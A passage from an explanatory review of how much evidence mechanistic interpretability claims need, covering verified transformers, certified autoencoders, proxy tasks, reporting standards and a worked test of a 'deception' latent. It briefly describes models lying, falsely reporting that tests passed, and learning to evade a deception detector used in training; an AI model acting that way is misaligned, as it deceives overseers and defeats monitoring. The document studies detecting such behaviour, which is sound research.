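Anani and colleagues' method scales to GPT-2 because it treats the discovery method as a black box and never analyses the network's arithmetic. Guarantees about the network's computation are harder to get. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained one for a model the size of GPT-2 on the task of closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double. To get it, Somani trained the model with simpler attention and activation functions, removed the steps that rescale its vectors, and replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs.

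The resulting circuit has three connections, and a solver verified it on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Anyone could check that many prompts by running them, but the solver also proved that the choice of mark stays the same if each final activation changes by up to 0.01.

The proof applies only to the rebuilt model, and only to its choice between two tokens on those prompts. In a smaller trial, Somani inserted a program and retrained the model in the ordinary way. The model regained its performance by bypassing the program, so Somani had to restrict what the training could change. The circuit for a very similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, matched the model exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads.

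Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with unmodified language models, mainly GPT-2, and certified sparse autoencoders and transcoders one layer at a time. For an autoencoder, the guarantee is that

|hᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ

for every coordinate i and every activation h in a region, where ĥ is the reconstruction. They built the region from a layer's activations on versions of a sentence with different synonyms, and filled in the space between them.

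At GPT-2's first layer, the typical certified δ was below 1, about as large as some of the activation changes caused by rewording. δ was larger at later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds reduced δ by about 90%.

Of the 20 most active latents, only two or three were certain to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this instability mostly to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. A small δ doesn't show that the latents' labels are correct, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

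To extend the guarantee to a whole model, they would have to show that every output of one layer falls inside the region they certified for the next. At layer 6, the certified region is still about five times too small. They used AI tools to formalise their proofs in the proof checker Lean, and similar tools could automate much of the manual work in compact proofs. Better provers might also discover why some errors cancel where people have missed the reason. But if Gross and colleagues are right that there is often no short reason, the bounds will stay loose however good the prover is.

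## How much evidence should a claim need?

Existing proofs cover only small networks, single layers, or models rebuilt to make proofs possible, so researchers must judge most claims on weaker evidence. How much evidence they require depends on what they want from an explanation. Somani (2026), in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, blames the field's disputes about methods on the lack of an agreed goal. Some researchers want explanations that people can follow, and others want scientific understanding. Somani wants to be able to trace a fault to a mechanism, fix it, and certify that the fix changed nothing else on a stated set of inputs.

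### Exploring before measuring

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 Anthropic note by Olah and Jermyn, argues that demanding numbers too early can make the evidence worse. Researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right basic concept, so they can't be sure what to measure. Olah and Jermyn cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same averages, spreads and correlation. One follows a noisy straight line and another a smooth curve, a difference that is obvious in a plot but can't be seen in those statistics.

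They criticise papers that define a metric and measure it carefully without showing that it tracks the property of interest. In one of their own projects with this problem, a change to dictionary learning looked promising in the summary statistics, and they didn't discover that the statistics were misleading until they looked at the features.

"Reflections on Qualitative Research" proposes the "signal of structure" as a standard for qualitative evidence. This is a pattern too detailed to be noise that also can't come from the instrument or any source other than the object being studied. When Robert Hooke saw cells under a microscope, the observation would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first.

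The hard part is ruling out other sources of a pattern. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that saliency maps fail here because their striking patterns mostly come from the input image. The same problem arises with text, since latents from random transformers can also have clear descriptions. A pattern can also be real while its interpretation is wrong. Cammarata explained the images for the cat and car neuron differently in 2020 and 2026, although the images had not changed.

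Potts worries instead that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, whereas a good benchmark score can get an unknown group noticed. Potts trained in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism as a "program" in 1995. More than 30 years later, it still hasn't become a theory. Potts helped create AxBench and admits some resentment about the attention that Anthropic's ideas receive.

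Potts agrees that benchmarks can tempt people to refine old ideas, but points out that a small team built AxBench in a few months, so a large company could easily explore freely and still offer fair comparisons. Olah and Jermyn accept quantitative measures but want them to develop from qualitative work. AxBench gives some support to their caution, because the autoencoders' detection scores rose sharply when researchers chose the latents differently. A striking pattern is a good reason to investigate further but weak evidence for any particular account of what a component does.

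### Judging by a task

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers choose a long-term goal, then a "proxy task" they can measure on today's models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. A task qualifies only if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting. They limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks, then look for a task that can check what they found.

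The team drew this lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder was useful. The team learned more by testing a prediction that probes on latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

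Google DeepMind warns that proxies can drift away from the goal. Suppose that in every lie in a benchmark, the model first writes "I should lie now". A detector that only looks for this sentence would score 100%, and so would one that recognises the intention to deceive. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two detectors, but the first would miss every lie the model doesn't announce. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the proxy but fail the real goal.

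The team proposes to keep attacking the proxy, test on different data, and replace the task when it stops tracking the goal. This is more practical than requiring conditions under which only one explanation fits, as Joshi and colleagues would prefer, because nobody can currently check such conditions on a large language model. But attacking a proxy exposes only the failures that somebody thinks of. Developers can also spoil a good proxy by using it in training, because a model penalised whenever a detector fires may learn to evade the detector.

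Proxy tasks can include tests of claims about mechanisms. Google DeepMind's team requires an explanation to predict something that could turn out false. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and the team counts that prediction as a valid task.

### Aiming for complete circuits

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of understanding networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A circuit should be sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else, and necessary, meaning the behaviour disappears without it. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once, while print statements give only a few clues per run. People who know why a safety method works can also better predict whether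 it will work on future models.

Gao prefers strict tests, such as applying causal scrubbing to a circuit, or replacing a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations and checking that performance doesn't fall. All existing methods score exactly zero on the strongest tests Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao thinks this leaves room for measurable progress, but that researchers have little incentive to publish a familiar-looking circuit that passes a harder test.

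The best evidence for Gao's optimism comes from language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Circuits in these models need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex as the Mary and John task. The circuit for that task has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The new circuits also work when researchers replace everything outside them with averages over general text, which is a harder test than using averages over the task's own prompts.

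However, the comparison is between different models, and Gao's team built the new ones to be simple. Gao acknowledges that neurons picked at random from them are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* adds that such models are extremely expensive to train and run, so developers are unlikely ever to pretrain frontier models this way. Gao's team hopes to fully interpret a moderate-sized model and learn principles that apply to others.

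A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because no person can hold all the detail in a large model, and being certain about even one answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even approximate answers difficult. The commenter asked how ambitious researchers differ from pragmatic ones if they settle for approximate answers.

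Another commenter replied that people should judge ambitious work by what it could achieve with ten years of effort, perhaps with AI doing much of the labour. That is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but it isn't evidence that a particular circuit is correct. Gao's two conditions, necessity and sufficiency, also don't require a circuit to be minimal, so a circuit with a thousand useless neurons added can still meet both.

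### Doubts that the aim is attainable

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott reject the goal in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a much simpler model.

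Compression also tends to discard exceptions, and many risks lie in unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott think past results support this. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse.

But an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to summarise the whole model. Somani points out that nobody can prove Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely. This answers the argument about size better than the argument about exceptions, because a guarantee for one set of inputs doesn't cover other inputs. Potts thinks the sceptics' timescale is too short. By Potts's count, Nanda's team spent about four years on full reverse-engineering, which might be expected to take 40 or even 400.

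The essay's verdict that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" dates from May 2025, before steering revealed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary tests had missed. But some of the vectors that revealed it came from pairs of short descriptions, which resembles representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. In this approach, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and amplify or suppress them. They have to label these patterns too, and someone who says that a pattern stands for honesty has to rule out the same mistakes as someone who says it of a single latent.

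### Rules for reporting evidence

Several groups have proposed rules that could apply to any of these goals. The Mary and John circuit is useful for comparing the rules because many people have tested it.

Méloux and colleagues would treat the circuit as an estimate from a sample, report how often each head reappears on fresh sentences, and compare the result with explicit alternatives such as random networks. But the reported uncertainty would still be very low if the search missed backup heads every time.

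Joshi and colleagues want the wording of a claim to match the kind of evidence behind it. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels, illustrated here with refusal:

- Association: activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses.
- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, a given change would have turned compliance into refusal.

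An average effect can hide what happens on individual prompts. Suppose a patch turns 30 refusals into compliance and 30 other answers into refusals. The refusal rate stays the same, although the patch changed 60 answers.

The third level is unreachable in medicine because a doctor can't give the same patient two treatments at the same moment. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation, so some counterfactuals about networks are easy to test. Knowing that the change removed only the intended concept is much harder. Joshi and colleagues also place claims of necessity and uniqueness at the third level, so ablation results would support "a circuit for this task" but not "the circuit".

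Researchers examined 186 claims from 50 papers to estimate how often claims are overstated. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main labelling under human oversight. About 54% of the claims had wording that could suggest more than the method supports, or 47% if conventional phrases don't count. When seven language models repeated the labelling with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

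The categories are part of the problem, because the labelling instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the paper's checklist for authors treats it as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues stress that the results don't show the papers' findings are wrong. Several groups have replicated the findings of one paper they used as an example, although its claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm is strongly worded.

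Lin and Liu (2026), in their own *Position*, focus on the assumptions that connect a measurement to a causal claim. For the Mary and John circuit, these include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the logit gap captures the behaviour. They want authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
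- list its assumptions in a numbered section
- test at least one assumption, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed

One person audited ten well-known papers for this study. None had a section dedicated to such assumptions, although six discussed assumptions in part. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so partly. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title, where one would be unlikely to appear. They agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions.

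A paper without the section may also still have tested its claims. The audit lists no test that could have falsified the Mary and John circuit, but Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness and reported where it failed. Lin and Liu also foresee authors adding boilerplate sections, and they ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from ones included only as a formality.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare explanations by their virtues, which include fitting the data, predicting new data, simplicity, and accounting for many observations with the same parts. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the score

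log₂(probability of the data given the explanation) − length of the explanation in bits

Suppose a researcher changes the label "deception" to "deception or magic tricks" because a latent also fires on magic tricks. If the addition takes 20 bits to state and makes the observed activations 1,000 times as probable, it saves only about 10 bits when describing the activations, so the original label is better. Counting bits this way discourages researchers from keeping a label by adding one exception after another.

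The virtues of an explanation can conflict. In the Mary and John circuit, for example, the version without backup heads is simpler and more faithful but less complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no fixed rule for weighing one virtue against another, and they say the field still lacks an agreed measure of simplicity. Their framework is more useful for choosing between two explanations than for deciding whether either is good enough.

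*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to value prediction on new data. In its hypothetical example, a neuron makes a translation model choose a masculine Spanish word for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to the person's gender. Researchers can tell which only by testing the model on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

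Lan and colleagues think a single round of peer review is not enough, because criticism often arrives later. Readers of the original Mary and John paper, for example, will not learn from it that the circuit later failed several statistical tests. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and comments, with guidelines that researchers can revise as evidence accumulates. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and warn readers of every affected claim when an assumption fails.

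Biologists set a precedent in 2001 with minimum reporting standards for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. But checking other people's work earns little credit, so Lan and colleagues suggest rewarding reviewers with public portfolios of their reviews. They have not yet recruited users for their platform, and they warn that passing a checklist can create false confidence.

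### Matching tests to claims

None of these rules sets a threshold that suits every claim, because claiming that a latent is active on some texts requires much less evidence than claiming that a model can't deceive without that latent. This table combines the rules with the tests from earlier sections, using the hypothetical claim "this latent detects deception".

| What the claim means | Tests it needs | Errors they catch |
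|---|---|---|
| The latent is active on deceptive text | Precision and recall on new text, including honest text on the same subjects | A label that is too broad, too narrow or about another property |
| Training produced the latent | The same search on networks with random weights; autoencoders trained from other random seeds | Structure that comes from the text; an accident of one training run |
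| The model uses the latent | Removing and strengthening it, with equally active latents as controls | Information that the model ignores; damage that any edit would cause |
| The latent represents deception | Swaps between matched prompts, with predicted results; several replacement rules | A related concept or a dormant pathway; an artefact of one replacement |
| Deception depends on this latent alone | Removing groups of components; searching for rival explanations | Backup components; other explanations that fit equally well |
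| The latent makes a good alarm | Comparison with a plain probe and with reading the transcript; trials on harmless models | Needless complexity; false alarms |
| The model never deceives unless the latent is active | A search for counterexamples, or a proof for a stated set of inputs | Rare failures that ordinary samples miss |

Suppose the latent's strongest examples are a forged reference, a phishing email and a cheating husband's excuse. A language model can use the label "deception" to tell the latent's active passages from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers then try 1,000 deceptive messages and 1,000 honest ones on the same subjects, and the latent fires on 400 of the first and 100 of the second:

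recall = 400 / 1,000 = 0.40

precision = 400 / 500 = 0.80

The precision looks good only because half of the messages are deceptive. If one message in 1,000 were deceptive, a million messages would include 1,000 deceptive ones, and the latent would fire on 400 of those and on 99,900 honest ones. Only about 0.4% of the messages it fired on would be deceptive, so even the claim that it "detects" deception is too strong.

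Many of the honest messages are reviews of spy novels and advice about scams. The researchers therefore collect cases where the chatbot reports "I ran the tests and they passed", and check the computer's logs to see whether it did. The latent fires on 5% of the false reports and 4% of the true ones. It evidently responds to the subject of deception and hardly at all to the chatbot's own false statements, so the researchers can claim only that the latent is often active on text about deception.

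Two checks support this weaker claim. No latent in 99 random copies of the network does as well on the 2,000 messages, and most autoencoders trained from other seeds contain a close match. The researchers next remove the latent while the chatbot plays a game that involves bluffing. The chatbot normally bluffs on 60% of 1,000 prompts. It bluffs on 45% without the latent, and on 58% when they instead remove equally active control latents. They can now say that the latent affects bluffing in this game.

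The researchers still can't say that the latent represents deception, which Joshi and colleagues use as an example of a claim at the highest level. Removing the latent also makes the chatbot worse at writing dialogue for fictional characters, so the latent may have more to do with pretending. To separate the two, the researchers would need some prompts that involve pretending without deceiving anyone, such as reading a part in a play, and others that involve deceiving without playing a role.

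A plain probe detects deception better than the latent does, catching 70% of the deceptive messages with the same number of false alarms. The strongest claim, that the chatbot never deceives unless the latent is active, is false if the latent misses even one lie. Even if the latent had caught all 300 lies in a test of 300, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that figure would apply only to lies like the ones tested.

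The researchers could defend this claim: "In this chatbot, the latent is often active on text about deception, and removing it reduced bluffing from 60% to 45% on 1,000 prompts from one game." An investigator could still use the latent to choose which transcripts to read first, but could not treat its inactivity as evidence that the chatbot was honest.
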